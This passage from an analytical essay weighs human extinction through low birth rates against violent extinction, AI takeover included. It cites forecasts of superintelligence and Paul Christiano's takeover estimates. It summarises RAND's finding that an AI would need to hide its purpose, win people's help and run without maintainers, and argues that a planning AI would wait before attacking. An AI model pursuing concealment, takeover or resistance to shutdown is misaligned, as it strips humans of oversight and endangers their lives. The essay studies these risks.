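Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, thinks forecasts like this greatly overestimate what AI can do in practice. He compares the task lengths that benchmark trends imply with those that OpenAI and Google measure in their own work. At an 80 percent success rate, the implied lengths are 33 times too long for OpenAI and 41 times too long for Google, and he says the gap is growing.

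Naam's comparison is a good reason to doubt precise dates. But even if the forecasters were wrong by 50 years, automated research would still arrive before falling birth rates had reduced the number of researchers very much.

### What can machines do in the physical world?

Even software that can do research can't physically replace a burnt-out transformer. *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) introduces a model for controlling robots that Google DeepMind released in November 2026. The company tested it by putting humanoid robots to work on active Mercedes-Benz production lines.

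The robots, made by the American company Apptronik, picked metal brackets out of bulk bins in the order the line needed them and put them into the right containers. They succeeded 96 percent of the time. The Chinese news site ifeng (2026), in *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5*, says the test took place in Kecskemét, Hungary, and Sindelfingen, Germany. It adds that DeepMind hasn't disclosed how long the test lasted, how many attempts it included or how fast the line was moving.

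A 96 percent success rate is impressive for a general-purpose robot but low for a system with nobody to help it. A robot that couldn't correct its mistakes would finish a job with 50 steps of this kind only 13 percent of the time. Robots that noticed a dropped bracket and picked it up would do far better, so recovering from errors may matter more than avoiding them.

General-purpose language models can also help control robots. *Do As I Can, Not As I Say* (Ahn et al., 2022) describes SayCan, a Google system in which a language model chooses the next step from a list of skills the robot has already learned. Ahn and colleagues tested it on a real robot in an office kitchen. Told that someone had spilled a drink, the robot could work out that it should fetch a sponge. Better reasoning in language models can therefore help robots do physical work, although fetching a sponge is much easier than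 finding and fixing an unfamiliar fault.

People built the places where all these robots work, and people supply their power and repair them. No existing group of machines mines its own materials, makes its own chips and builds its own successors. Physical automation is much further from that standard than automated research is.

Experts disagree sharply about how soon machines could carry on without people. In January 2026, Cotra thought a fully self-sufficient AI population was plausible within five to ten years. The journalist Timothy B. Lee, who debates her in *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, thinks it might never happen. They discuss the limits of today's humanoid robots, as well as tacit knowledge, the skill that experienced workers have never written down. For example, a technician may know that a pump is about to fail from a sound that no manual mentions.

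Machines could be self-sufficient only if every job they depend on were automated, and profit may not push companies that far. While people are available, a firm saves little by automating the last few rare jobs. A shrinking workforce would change this by making those jobs harder and more expensive to fill. Falling birth rates could therefore help bring about the machine economy that outlasts people.

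According to 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast*, AI improving its own algorithms might transform AI in months, while other feedback loops may take five to 20 years. Robots that build robot factories would be one of the slower loops. Even if that loop took 200 years, ten times the upper estimate, it would be complete well before today's fertility rates led to extinction.

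### Would machines stop when the last person died?

Dougan thinks machines will not outlast us. He begins with the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why we see no sign of other civilisations if life is common. If they died out through falling birth rates, as he proposes, their machines could still have carried on and spread through the galaxy, where we should see them. Since we don't, Dougan concludes that machines never become conscious but remain tools, and that ours will stop running once nobody needs them.

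Dougan's explanation of the silent galaxy depends on this conclusion. If machines usually outlasted their makers and spread, the loss of the makers would do little to explain the silence.

The argument requires that other civilisations existed, because otherwise there were never any machines for us to see. Dougan himself cites the physicist Brandon Carter's argument that life must have passed through at least two extremely improbable steps to reach our stage, which makes it more likely that we are alone.

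Suppose we start with a 50 percent estimate that machines usually spread after their makers die out, and a 50 percent estimate that they usually stop. Suppose also that there is a 60 percent chance that no other civilisation has ever arisen close enough for us to notice. We would then be certain to see an empty sky if machines stop, and would still have a 60 percent chance of seeing one if they spread. Seeing an empty sky should therefore lower our estimate that machines spread from 50 percent to about 38 percent. That is some evidence for Dougan's view, but far too little to establish it.

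Machines could also survive without spreading. A self-maintaining industry that stayed on one planet for a million years would probably be invisible from Earth. If machines did spread rapidly and take over the planets they reached, humans could only have evolved somewhere the machines hadn't yet reached, so we would expect to see none nearby even if they were common elsewhere.

The weakest premise in Dougan's argument is that machines must be conscious to act independently. Consciousness means having experiences, such as feeling pain or seeing red, while autonomy means being able to keep going without instructions. Dougan assumes the two go together without arguing for it. Bacteria have maintained and copied themselves for billions of years, and few people think they have experiences. A newborn baby presumably does have experiences but can't survive alone. If autonomy required consciousness,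 Nick Bostrom's scenario of a highly productive civilisation with nobody conscious in it would be impossible.

Some philosophers think that any system able to plan and respond flexibly enough would also be conscious. If they are right, we could infer that machines were conscious from seeing them act independently. But this wouldn't help Dougan much, because we wouldn't need to settle whether machines were conscious before predicting what they could do.

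Machines can keep running when nobody needs them. A refrigerator in an empty house runs until it breaks or the power fails. How long machines would carry on without people depends on whether anything else could repair them and keep the power on.

Dougan's own timetable makes it unlikely that people and machines would disappear at the same time. In his main scenario, no more than 10,000 people are alive during the last six centuries, too few to run the world's mines, power stations and chip factories. Either machines would already have been running these for centuries, so the last death would change little, or advanced machines would have broken down long before the last person died.

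## Would violent extinction come first?

Even if women everywhere averaged only about one child, humanity would last roughly another 830 years. Low birth rates can therefore cause extinction only if nothing kills everyone first and nothing reverses the decline. Statisticians call such possibilities competing risks, because whichever happens first prevents the others.

### The arithmetic of competing risks

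Suppose the hazard rate for violent extinction is the same every year, and call it h. The chance that humanity gets through T years without a violent end is then:

e^(−hT)

The table applies this to the time humanity would last in three cases: 110 years if all births stopped now, 830 years at a net reproduction rate of 0.5, and 1,615 years at a rate of 0.7.

| Hazard rate per year | Chance of lasting 110 years | 830 years | 1,615 years |
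|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 99% | 92% | 85% |
| 0.1% | 90% | 44% | 20% |
| 1% | 33% | 0.02% | 0.00001% |

If the risk of violent extinction is 1 percent a year, a violent end would almost certainly come before low birth rates could end humanity. At 0.01 percent a year, it probably wouldn't. For the 830-year decline, the odds are even at a risk of about 0.08 percent a year, or 8 percent per century. For the 1,615-year decline, they are even at about 4 percent per century, because a slower decline leaves more time for a violent end.

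Fertility could also recover. If r is the chance each year that it returns to replacement for good, the chance that the decline runs its full course is:

e^(−(h + r)T)

Suppose the annual chance that fertility recovers, r, is 0.5 percent. The average wait for a recovery is then 200 years, about as long as a closed community that doubled every 20 years would need to outnumber everyone else. Even with no risk of violent extinction, the decline would have only a 1.6 percent chance of lasting the full 830 years. If the annual risk of violent extinction, h, is 0.01 percent, demographic extinction has a 1.5 percent chance over that period, while violent extinction has an 8 percent chance because it can also happen after fertility has recovered. So violent extinction could be more likely even in a very safe world.

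### Ord's estimates

Natural dangers such as asteroids and supervolcanoes hardly affect this calculation. In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord put their combined chance of causing an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years at about one in 10,000. He put the total risk from all dangers at one in six, including one in ten from AI whose goals conflict with ours, one in thirty from engineered pandemics, and about one in 1,000 each from nuclear war and climate change.

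Ord warned readers not to treat these figures as objective or precise. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates* quotes him as saying they are meant "to show the right order of magnitude". An existential catastrophe also includes a permanent collapse or loss of humanity's prospects that leaves people alive, so his figures for extinction alone would be lower.

*The Precipice revisited* (Ord, 2024) reviewed how the dangers had changed. The risk from climate change had fallen as countries made progress on emissions and extreme warming came to look less likely. The risk of nuclear war had risen with Russia's invasion of Ukraine and the prospect of a new arms race. The COVID-19 pandemic had exposed weak institutions but led to better vaccines.

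If humanity faced a one-in-six chance of extinction every century, it would have a 22 percent chance of lasting 830 years. But Ord doesn't expect the danger to stay that high. He thinks the perilous period began with the first atomic bomb test in 1945 and will probably last no more than a few centuries, because humanity will either learn enough restraint or destroy itself.

### If most of the danger comes early

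The danger might be concentrated even more, in the few decades when superintelligence arrives. Suppose the chance of violent extinction during the next 30 years is p, and the hazard rate then falls to 0.01 percent a year. The chance of lasting 830 years is:

(1 − p) × e^(−0.0001 × 800)

The table compares this with a world in which the danger of the first 30 years never lets up.

| Chance of violent extinction in the first 30 years | Chance of lasting 830 years if the danger then passes | If it continues at the same rate |
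|---|---|---|
| 1% | 91% | 76% |
| 5% | 88% | 24% |
| 10% | 83% | 5% |
| 50% | 46% | practically zero |

Two people who agree completely about the next 30 years can still disagree about which ending is likelier. A long decline makes violent extinction inevitable only if the danger lasts.

There are reasons to expect the danger of violent extinction to pass. If people learn to control superintelligent machines, they could use them to detect new diseases early and to keep other machines in check. If they fail, extinction would probably come soon. But each new generation of machines might bring its own dangers, and control could break down even after working for fifty years.

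Uncertainty about the hazard rate has a similar effect. Suppose it is equally likely to be 0.01 percent or 1 percent a year. Humanity's chance of lasting 830 years is 92 percent at the lower rate and 0.02 percent at the higher one, so its overall chance is the average of the two, 46 percent. Averaging the hazard rates instead gives about 0.5 percent a year, which wrongly implies a 1.5 percent chance of survival. If humanity were still alive in 300 years, that would be good evidence for the lower rate.

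### How hard is it to kill everyone?

In 2025 RAND, an American research organisation known for its work on nuclear strategy, published *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*. Michael Vermeer, who led the project, explains its method in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* He and two colleagues, an engineer and a mathematician, began with the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, because people were too adaptable, numerous and spread out. They then tried to disprove it, asking only whether an AI could kill everyone, not whether it would try.

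Vermeer's team found no plausible way for an AI to cause human extinction with nuclear weapons. Even if it launched every warhead in the world, some people would probably survive and could rebuild the population. An engineered disease that killed 99.99 percent of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and Vermeer thinks a few thousand would be enough for an eventual recovery. To cause extinction, an attacker would therefore also have to reach the communities that had isolated themselves. The team couldn't tell whether this was likely, but couldn't rule it out.

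They also concluded that deliberately heating the planet could in principle make the Earth uninhabitable. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* reports that they called this "a true extinction threat" but found it unclear how AI would help bring it about.

For comparison, at a net reproduction rate of 0.7, low birth rates would take about 660 years to reduce 10 billion people to 800,000.

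The RAND team concluded that an AI would fail to cause human extinction unless it had four things: the aim of doing so, control of the necessary physical systems, the ability to persuade people to help while hiding its purpose, and the ability to keep running without human maintainers. If each had an independent 50 percent chance, an AI would have all four about 6 percent of the time. But they aren't independent, because a superintelligence capable enough to run its own power stations would probably also be good at deceiving people.

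An AI that planned ahead would have a reason to wait until it could run without human maintainers before attacking. This suggests that the danger of a deliberate machine attack is greatest after that point, which Cotra thought could come within five to ten years. This reasoning doesn't apply to a reckless AI, or to people who use AI to help them build weapons.

RAND's work is good evidence that extinction is much harder to cause than a catastrophe that kills billions. It is weaker evidence about what a superintelligence could do, because a superintelligence might find methods that the three researchers hadn't thought of in 2025.

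### What AI researchers expect

In the best-known survey, the research group AI Impacts questioned 2,778 AI researchers in 2023. One question asked for the probability that AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a median of 5 percent and a mean of 16.2 percent among the 1,321 people who answered it. The mean is higher because some respondents gave very high probabilities. AI Impacts' *FAQ* adds that four versions of the question produced similar medians, although one was 10 percent.

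These figures are hard to use here because the question covers more than violent extinction. It includes futures in which people lose control but go on living. It would also include machines ending humanity through low birth rates, so part of the 5 percent could reflect that outcome instead of a violent one.

The answers also depend heavily on who gives them. When researchers put almost the same question to the audience at a Harvard event on AI risk, the mean was 50.5 percent, but people who attend such an event are presumably more worried than most. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists well-known experts' estimates of "doom", from below 0.01 percent for Yann LeCun to 20 percent for Yoshua Bengio and 99.9 percent for Roman Yampolskiy, and warns that people use the word for different outcomes.

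Some researchers object to surveys that ask about the risk of extinction. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, the computer scientist Thomas Dietterich criticises AI Impacts for framing its questions around extinction. O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) argue in *What are AI researchers worried about?* that asking for probabilities treats researchers as if they had special access to the future and hides how uncertain they are.

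In mid-2024, 4,260 AI researchers completed a survey that included a question about the one thing that worried them most. Only 3 percent of answers named existential risk, and another 4 percent named alignment and control. The most common answer was malicious use, at 11 percent, followed by misuse and misinformation. About 87 percent of the researchers thought AI's benefits outweighed or balanced its risks.

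The two surveys are more compatible than they look, because someone can give extinction a 5 percent chance and still worry more about fraud and fake news, which are already happening. O'Donovan and colleagues have good evidence that extinction doesn't dominate researchers' concerns, but they didn't measure how likely researchers think it is. Both surveys are more than two years old, and AI has changed a great deal since.

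The sceptics are right that nobody can check these probabilities against experience, but that is as much a reason to distrust very low estimates as high ones. The competing-risks calculation should therefore use a range. Between 1 and 10 percent, its conclusion depends much more on how long the danger lasts than on the exact probability.

### The warnings of November 2026

Forecasts for advanced AI moved sharply earlier in autumn 2026. Lifland and colleagues forecast a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. They also give a 35–65 percent chance that AI will outperform top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. An AI that capable would come close to meeting this report's definition of superintelligence. They think companies are not on track to give such systems the right goals.

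Their forecast could easily change again. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model gave less than a 4 percent chance that AI would be speeding up its own development as much as it now appears to be. The surprise is evidence both that AI is advancing quickly and that their model was a poor guide.

Paul Christiano, who helped develop the standard method of training AI on people's ratings of its answers, is even more worried. At a public lecture in Toronto, he warned of "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years" (Field, 2026, *'Sock puppets'*). By a takeover, he means that AI systems pursuing their own goals would "call the shots", and anyone who tried to stop them would be as powerless as a private citizen trying to stop the US military (Wells, 2026, *Driverless*). If development continues as fast as possible, he thinks the chance of this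 within three years is "something like a coin flip".

A week later, Paul Christiano put the risk of an AI takeover in the next year closer to 10 percent than to 1 percent, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*. He also saw perhaps a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year unless the industry slows down. Christiano sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation but said he was speaking as a private citizen. According to Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, he gives no single current approach better than even odds of keeping a superintelligence under control.

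Christiano is forecasting a takeover, which might not kill everyone. He considers it "reasonably likely" that many people would die during the transition or soon after, and says a takeover would end human self-determination even if they didn't. Suppose the chance of a takeover is 50 percent, and one takeover in four ends with everyone dead. The chance of violent extinction is then about 12 percent. If the risk of extinction afterwards fell to 0.01 percent a year, humanity would have an 81 percent chance of lasting 830 years, though quite possibly under machine rule.

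Sceptics have several replies, one of which rests on the 2026 International AI Safety Report, cited in Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026). The report found that the systems of the time couldn't cause humanity to lose control. They would first have to become much better at long-term planning, hiding what they were doing and resisting attempts to shut them down. This judgement is reasonable for the systems the report's contributors examined, but it goes out of date quickly because the length of the tasks AI can complete doubles every few months.

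In 2025 Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real* noted that language models were no longer improving as rapidly as in 2022 and 2023, and that many researchers doubted the dominant approach would lead to human-level AI. Progress in 2026 has largely removed the evidence for a plateau, which weakens this case for scepticism. Sceptics have better arguments about the physical world. Machines still depend on people for power, repairs and chips, and an AI that excels at research has no obvious way to reach every village on Earth.

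### When machines prevent births

A takeover could also end humanity without killing anyone, if the machines in charge prevented people from having children. This fits the definition of demographic extinction, but it makes more sense to count it as an attack when comparing likelihoods, because its probability depends on whether machines gain power over people and how they use it. Today's fertility rates don't help predict either.

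If births stopped entirely, humanity would die out in only about 110 years, which leaves far less time for some other catastrophe to happen first. At a hazard rate of 0.1 percent a year, humanity has a 90 percent chance of avoiding one for that long, compared with 44 percent over 830 years. People would notice within a year that no babies were being born, but whether they could do anything about it would depend on how much power they had left.

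A decision by everyone to stop having children would still count as demographic extinction, provided they could freely change their minds.

### Does a smaller population make extinction easier?

A catastrophe that killed 99.99 percent of today's 8.2 billion people would leave about 820,000. The same death rate would leave 10,000 survivors from a population of 100 million, and 1,000 from a population of 10 million. Low birth rates could therefore turn a survivable disaster into a fatal one. A shrinking population would also be more exposed if it gathered in a few large cities than if it were scattered among isolated farming communities.

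In *Catastrophe, Social Collapse, and Human Extinction* (2007), Robin Hanson notes that the severity of many kinds of disaster seems to follow a power law, in which each doubling of the death toll makes an event rarer by the same factor. For wars and earthquakes, this pattern implies that most of the expected harm comes from events that would kill most people on Earth.

Suppose a disaster that kills 100 times as many people is 10 times as rare. A disaster big enough to kill everyone would then be 10 times as common with 100 million people alive as with 10 billion. If the hazard rate starts at 0.01 percent a year and the net reproduction rate is 0.7, the hazard rate doubles about every century. The cumulative chance of violent extinction passes 50 percent after about 550 years, when roughly 4 million people remain. With a constant hazard rate, that chance would be about 5 percent by then.

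This probably exaggerates the effect, because wars between small countries kill fewer people than wars between large ones, and epidemics spread less easily among scattered communities. But it is a good reason to doubt that a population would dwindle undisturbed to its last member. Low birth rates might reduce humanity to a few million people, who might then be killed by a disaster that a larger population would have survived. That would be a violent extinction by definition, even though low birth rates had caused most of the decline.

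Catastrophes that leave survivors could also affect birth rates. Hanson points out that a modern economy depends on carefully matched parts, so a large disruption can reduce production far more than the direct damage alone would. RAND's researchers warn that the survivors of a collapse would be "far more vulnerable to the next catastrophe".

The online discussion *Population after a catastrophe* includes an argument that a society thrown back to pre-industrial conditions might never recover, because it would have less fossil fuel and a damaged climate, and so would probably die out eventually. One participant replies that industry might survive in some places even if 90 percent of people died. This seems right, since 820 million people would still be alive.

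If modern life keeps families small, as Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick suspect, losing it might bring large families back. A catastrophe that left survivors could then end the demographic decline.

Falling birth rates don't make much difference to the danger from superintelligence if it arrives soon. The world population probably won't peak for decades, so machines that attacked people before then would face eight to ten billion of them. Low birth rates could still make people somewhat more vulnerable, because countries with too few young workers have more reason to let machines run farms, hospitals and power grids. An AI that ran those systems would already control much of the physical world.

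### What would make falling births the likelier ending?

Let V be the chance of a violent end over the whole period of decline, and c the chance that fertility never recovers during it. Demographic extinction is likelier than violent extinction when:

c × (1 − V) > V

Suppose the chance of violent extinction is 10 percent over the next 30 years and 0.01 percent per year after that. Over 830 years, V is then about 17 percent, so c has to be above 20 percent for demographic extinction to be the likelier ending. That requires the yearly chance of a lasting recovery to stay below roughly one in 500. If V is more than 50 percent, demographic extinction can't be the likelier ending, whatever happens to birth rates.

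Someone who expects falling births to end humanity must therefore believe that superintelligence will arrive without killing everyone, and that the following centuries will be much safer than Ord estimates this one to be. They must also believe that no high-fertility group will reverse the decline. Recovery would be less likely if machines actively kept birth rates low, for instance by providing artificial partners. At more typical fertility rates, these conditions have to hold for about twice as long.

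People who expect a violent end don't have to assume anything about birth rates, but they do have to assume either a very high danger for a short time or a lower danger that lasts for centuries. They also have to assume that the catastrophe will reach isolated communities as well as cities, since otherwise enough people could survive to start again.

Recovery seems considerably more likely than people who expect demographic extinction must assume. If the chance of recovery is 0.5 percent each year and the violent risks are the same as before, then over 830 years the chance of violent extinction is 17 percent and the chance of demographic extinction is about 1 percent. In the remaining 82 percent of cases, humanity is still alive.

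## Would dying out through low birth rates be less bad than being killed?

If low birth rates ended humanity, nobody would have to die early. A violent extinction today would kill about 8.2 billion people. Assuming they would otherwise have lived another 40 years on average, they would lose about 330 billion years of life in total, in addition to suffering terror and pain.

A slow decline would hurt people too. Schools and hospitals would close as towns emptied, and many old people would have no family. Spears and his colleagues expect about 26 billion more births if fertility never recovers, so these harms would affect many people. But for the total harm to match that of the killing, each of those 26 billion would have to lose the equivalent of more than 12 years of life. That seems far too much if living standards never fall during the decline, as in Jones's model.

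Low birth rates would therefore be a much better way for humanity to end. Philosophers disagree about how much that matters, because some think the worst thing about extinction is what comes afterwards.

### Going extinct and being extinct

The philosopher Émile Torres distinguishes the process of going extinct from the condition of being extinct. Dying and being dead differ in a similar way. Someone can dread a painful death without minding the thought of no longer existing.

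Nearly everyone agrees that going extinct would be bad if it made people suffer or cut their lives short. On what Torres calls an equivalence view, nothing else about extinction is bad, so the end of humanity wouldn't be bad if everyone freely decided not to have children and nobody suffered as a result. Torres broadly holds this view, and still thinks a violent extinction would be unimaginably terrible.

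On a further-loss view, being extinct is also bad, because the world would lack things such as the happiness of future people or the art and science they would have produced. Henry Sidgwick, a nineteenth-century utilitarian, saw nothing wrong with one person's celibacy, but he thought a universal refusal to have children "would be the greatest of conceivable crimes".

A few philosophers think humanity's absence would be an improvement. David Benatar argues that the absence of pain is good even if nobody is there to enjoy it, while the absence of pleasure is bad only if it deprives somebody. He concludes that coming into existence is always a harm. Benatar rejects a "killing-extinction" and favours a "dying-extinction", in which people stop having children. But his argument also implies that it would be better never to start a blissful life containing a single pinprick, which is very hard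 to believe.

On all these views, dying out through low birth rates is less bad than being killed. The difference is enormous on an equivalence view but nearly disappears on some further-loss views.

### How much of the future would each ending cost?

In 1983 the astronomer Carl Sagan estimated that 500 trillion people could still be born if humanity lasted another 10 million years with a stable population and 100-year lives. Killing everyone now would lose all of those future lives, while an unending population decline, with 26 billion expected births, would lose 99.995 percent of them.

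These proportions depend on how long humanity would otherwise last. If it had only another 1,000 years, with 10 billion people alive at any time and each living 100 years, about 100 billion lives would be at stake. A slow decline would preserve roughly a quarter of them.

The comparison also assumes that the decline continues until extinction. A shrinking population has centuries to change course, unlike one that is killed. On Sagan's figures, even a 1 percent chance of a full recovery adds an average of 5 trillion future lives, almost 200 times as many as the decline would contain. Someone who cares only about the number of future lives should therefore be far more alarmed by an imminent massacre than by low fertility, even if they think the two endings would be almost equally bad once complete.

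### Does it matter if nobody is left to miss us?

Geruso and Spears argue in their book *After the Spike* (2025) that additional good lives have value for the people who live them, whatever those people do for anyone else. A person who loves, works and enjoys music has something worth having, which would not exist if nobody had been born.

The philosopher Jan Narveson denied that this gives us a reason to create people. He thought morality was about making people happy, and a person who never exists can't be worse off for it. This fits the common belief that couples do nobody wrong by choosing not to have children. But most people also think it would be wrong to conceive a child who would know only agony. If they're right, anyone who agrees with Narveson has to explain why the badness of a possible life can count against creating it but its goodness can't count in favour.

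Judging outcomes by total well-being also has a problem. Derek Parfit pointed out that it would make a large enough population with lives barely worth living better than a smaller population with wonderful lives, which he called the repugnant conclusion. This gives us a reason to doubt that the total is all that matters, but it doesn't show that an additional happy life is worth nothing.

James Lenman, in *On Becoming Extinct* (2002), finds little reason to regret extinction from an impersonal point of view, one that takes no account of who we are or when we live. He argues that humanity will end eventually whatever we do, so some generation must be the last, and delaying the end only changes which people suffer that fate. Lenman thinks we have good reasons to avoid being the last generation, but those reasons come from our own lives and attachments.

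Lenman's argument is strongest about the suffering of the last people, which delaying extinction would only postpone, and less convincing about everything else. Most people would rather have 80 good years than 20, even though they die either way, because the extra 60 are worth having. To resist the same conclusion about humanity, Lenman has to deny that more good generations make the whole history better.

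Johann Frick agrees with Narveson that the happiness of possible people gives us no reason to create them, but he still thinks we should prevent extinction. In *On the Survival of Humanity* (2017), he argues that humanity, with its capacity for reasoning, morality and art, is valuable for its own sake, and that the right response to something valuable is often to preserve it. For example, we can have a reason to save a language without thinking it should have as many speakers as possible.

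This matters in practice because earlier calculations suggest that a large fall in population is much more likely than extinction. If the world settled at 300 million people, Frick's reason would be satisfied as long as those people were secure, but Geruso and Spears would count billions of missing lives in every century.

### A world without births

Samuel Scheffler, in *Death and the Afterlife* (2013), asks how people would feel if they knew that nobody would be born after them. He borrows the case from P. D. James's novel *The Children of Men*, in which all humans have become infertile. Nobody dies early, so nothing has gone wrong if we count only early deaths.

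Scheffler thinks many people would nevertheless lose interest in much of what they do. A researcher working on a cancer treatment that is 50 years away would have no future patients to help. People might also stop caring about activities with no obvious link to the future, such as writing novels or studying history, because these belong to traditions they expect others to continue. If he is right, our interest in our own lives depends on future strangers more than we realise, and extinction would do serious harm even if nobody were killed.

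This is a conjecture about psychology, and people might adapt better than Scheffler expects. Some would go on looking after their friends, playing music and growing food, because much of the value of these activities is in the present. Most people already accept that humanity will end someday and aren't troubled by it. Scheffler can reply that an ending in a billion years is different from one that today's schoolchildren will live to see.

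How bad dying out would be depends heavily on how fast the population declines. If births stopped at once, all 8.2 billion people would live in a world without successors. At a net reproduction rate of 0.7, every generation but the last would have children to teach. By the formula for declining generations, only about 33,000 people would ever belong to generations of 10,000 or fewer. The despair that Scheffler describes could start earlier if people saw the end coming, but it would still affect far fewer people than a sudden end to births.

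The harm might also be smaller if machines carried on the work. A mathematician could leave an unfinished proof to a machine and perhaps feel that somebody would appreciate it, but the cancer researcher's work would have no one left to help, because machines don't get cancer.

### Should humanity make way for something better?

Shiller's *In Defense of Artificial Replacement* (2017) argues that humanity should let itself die out and leave the Earth's resources to artificial beings with better lives. Shiller assumes that people will be able to make minds that match natural ones in every morally relevant way, including consciousness and the capacity for love. He also assumes that it will be fairly easy to leave out human defects such as ageing, cruelty and desires that nothing can satisfy. Evolution favoured traits that helped our ancestors survive, whether or not those traits made them happy.

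Shiller's moral premise is that we should greatly improve the well-being of future generations when doing so requires comparatively little sacrifice from us, even if it changes who will exist. To support this, he notes that most people already agree it would be wrong to profit now by badly damaging the climate, even though the victims would owe their existence to the same policies, since our choices affect who is born. If that doesn't excuse harming future generations, he sees no good reason why it should excuse failing to benefit them.

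Shiller concludes that if the limited land, energy and materials we use could support much better artificial lives, we should use them for that. He suggests that humanity deliberately make room for these lives through a "gradual petering out", with each generation much smaller than the last. He rejects force and suicide, and he doesn't want to bar anyone from having children.

Shiller answers several objections. Struggle may make life meaningful, but designers could give artificial beings whatever amount of struggle was best for them, and it would be an amazing coincidence if humans already had the right amount. Medicine might cure human defects, but Shiller expects it to be easier to build a new kind of creature than to repair an old one, and people would still need a lot of farmland. Some people value humanity because it adds to the world's diversity, but he replies that artificial beings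 could vary much more than people do. He adds that a token number of humans could remain in small communities.

This last concession weakens Shiller's argument more than he acknowledges. A remaining population of 10 million would use only about 0.1 percent of the resources that 8.2 billion people use at the same standard of living. Letting those 10 million die out as well would add almost nothing to the machines' well-being, but it would end humanity. His argument therefore supports a small human population much better than it supports extinction.

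A planned end to humanity may also harm people alive now too much for Shiller's argument to work. His premise applies only when the sacrifice is comparatively small, and if Scheffler is right, they would lose much of what gives their lives meaning. Shiller thinks the last humans needn't feel lonely because they would have their artificial offspring for company, but that helps only people who can see a machine as a successor.

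Frick's view suggests a deeper objection. We may have strong reasons to ensure that whoever exists in the future lives well, but no reason to exchange one population for a happier one. If we did have such a reason, a nation whose citizens were prone to painful illnesses ought to gradually die out in favour of healthier foreigners. Shiller accepts an implication almost as startling. He finds it about as plausible that we should replace all animal life on Earth with artificial creatures.

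Shiller allows that sceptics can take the argument as proof that one of its assumptions is false. They could deny that artificial minds are possible or that we could recognise them, insist that something about humanity is irreplaceable, or hold that we owe future generations very little. He thinks the last position is extreme, and warns that anyone who relies on doubts about artificial minds may have to reconsider as science advances.

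### Are the machines our descendants?

Hans Moravec, who saw robots as humanity's children, called them "much more likely to resurrect us than our biological children are" in an interview that Elon University records. Richard Sutton, a leading reinforcement learning researcher, thinks AI will inevitably succeed us and that we shouldn't resist, according to Truthdig's *Team Human vs. Team Posthuman*.

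Robin Hanson, who also regards advanced AIs as our descendants, points out that human values have changed greatly over the past thousand years and would probably keep changing without AI. If we could meet our biological descendants in the year 4000, many of their beliefs might horrify us. Hanson therefore thinks it is inconsistent to condemn AIs just because their values would differ from ours, especially since AIs learn from human culture.

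This is a fair reply to people who assume that a biological future would preserve today's values. But children inherit bodies like their parents' as well as culture, and we don't seriously doubt that they feel joy and pain. A machine could know all of Shakespeare and feel nothing. Being made by humans isn't enough either, since humans also make things that feel nothing.

Descent also would not excuse murder, just as being someone's child does not excuse killing them. At most, the argument makes being extinct less bad, because someone would inherit the future. It does not change how bad a violent takeover would be for its victims.

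Some philosophers avoid the problem by defining "human" broadly. Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill include non-biological descendants whose moral status is at least comparable to ours. Under that definition, *Homo sapiens* could die out without humanity going extinct. Two people might therefore both promise to prevent human extinction even if one of them is working to replace the species the other wants to save.

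Torres (2026), in *"AI Successionism" Is Dangerously Misleading*, distinguishes people who want to hand the world over to AIs as separate beings from people who hope to become posthuman themselves by merging with machines or uploading their minds. If uploading worked, the second group would lose only their biological form. Anyone who couldn't or wouldn't upload would still be among the last humans.

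In *Human Extinction and AI*, Andrea Lavazza and Murilo Vilaça (2024) hold that humans collectively have absolute intrinsic value and that we should preserve them. They consider creating a successor that could carry on this value only if a severe threat, such as an incurable virus, had brought humanity to the brink of extinction. Applied to low birth rates, their view would mean trying every acceptable way to restore fertility before building a successor, and a population still in the billions would be nowhere near needing one.

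### Would machines have anything to live for?

If the machines that outlasted us weren't conscious, nothing would go well or badly for anyone after the last person died. Factories might run and telescopes might collect data, but nobody would enjoy the discoveries. For people who value well-being, this future would be no better than a dead planet, even if humanity had ended peacefully.

If the machines were conscious and happy, the same people might think that little had been lost, or even that the world had improved, but an empty planet would be better than one inhabited by conscious machines that were miserable.

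Shiller's case for machine consciousness starts from the brain. Neurons seem to control everything we do, and engineers are getting better at reproducing what neurons do. If artificial neurons in the right arrangement produced a creature that behaved exactly like a person, it would be hard to explain why the person had experiences and the creature didn't. But consciousness might depend on features of living tissue that an artificial neuron leaves out, and an AI that behaves like a person needn't work like a brain. A chatbot's reports of its feelings are weak evidence that it has any, because it learned to talk from people who described theirs. Shiller calls it "a very reasonable stance" to doubt that we could ever know whether a machine is conscious.

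Whether machines would share human values is a separate question from whether they would be conscious. A conscious machine might take intense pleasure in something we would find pointless, such as counting grains of sand, while an unconscious one might look after museums and perform Bach forever. Someone who thinks only happiness matters should prefer the first, but someone who cares about human achievements might see more of humanity in the second.

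Neither kind of inheritance is safe to assume. Companies may fail to give the first machines good values, and competition could remove those values from later ones, as Bostrom feared.

Uncertainty alone doesn't defeat the case for replacement, though. Suppose the resources that support one human life worth 1 unit could support machine lives worth 10 if they were happy, 0 if they weren't conscious, and −10 if they were miserable. With chances of 30, 60 and 10 percent, the average is:

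0.3 × 10 + 0.6 × 0 + 0.1 × (−10) = 2

On these invented figures, replacement looks twice as good as carrying on, even though the machines probably feel nothing.

The calculation leaves out the option of waiting. People could study machine minds for another century or two before deciding, a very short delay compared with a future of millions of years. Once everyone had died, there might be nobody left who cared about the answer and could correct a mistake. A slow decline leaves people a long time in which they could still choose to wait, unless the machines take control before people have found out what they are.

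### How much of the decline would people choose?

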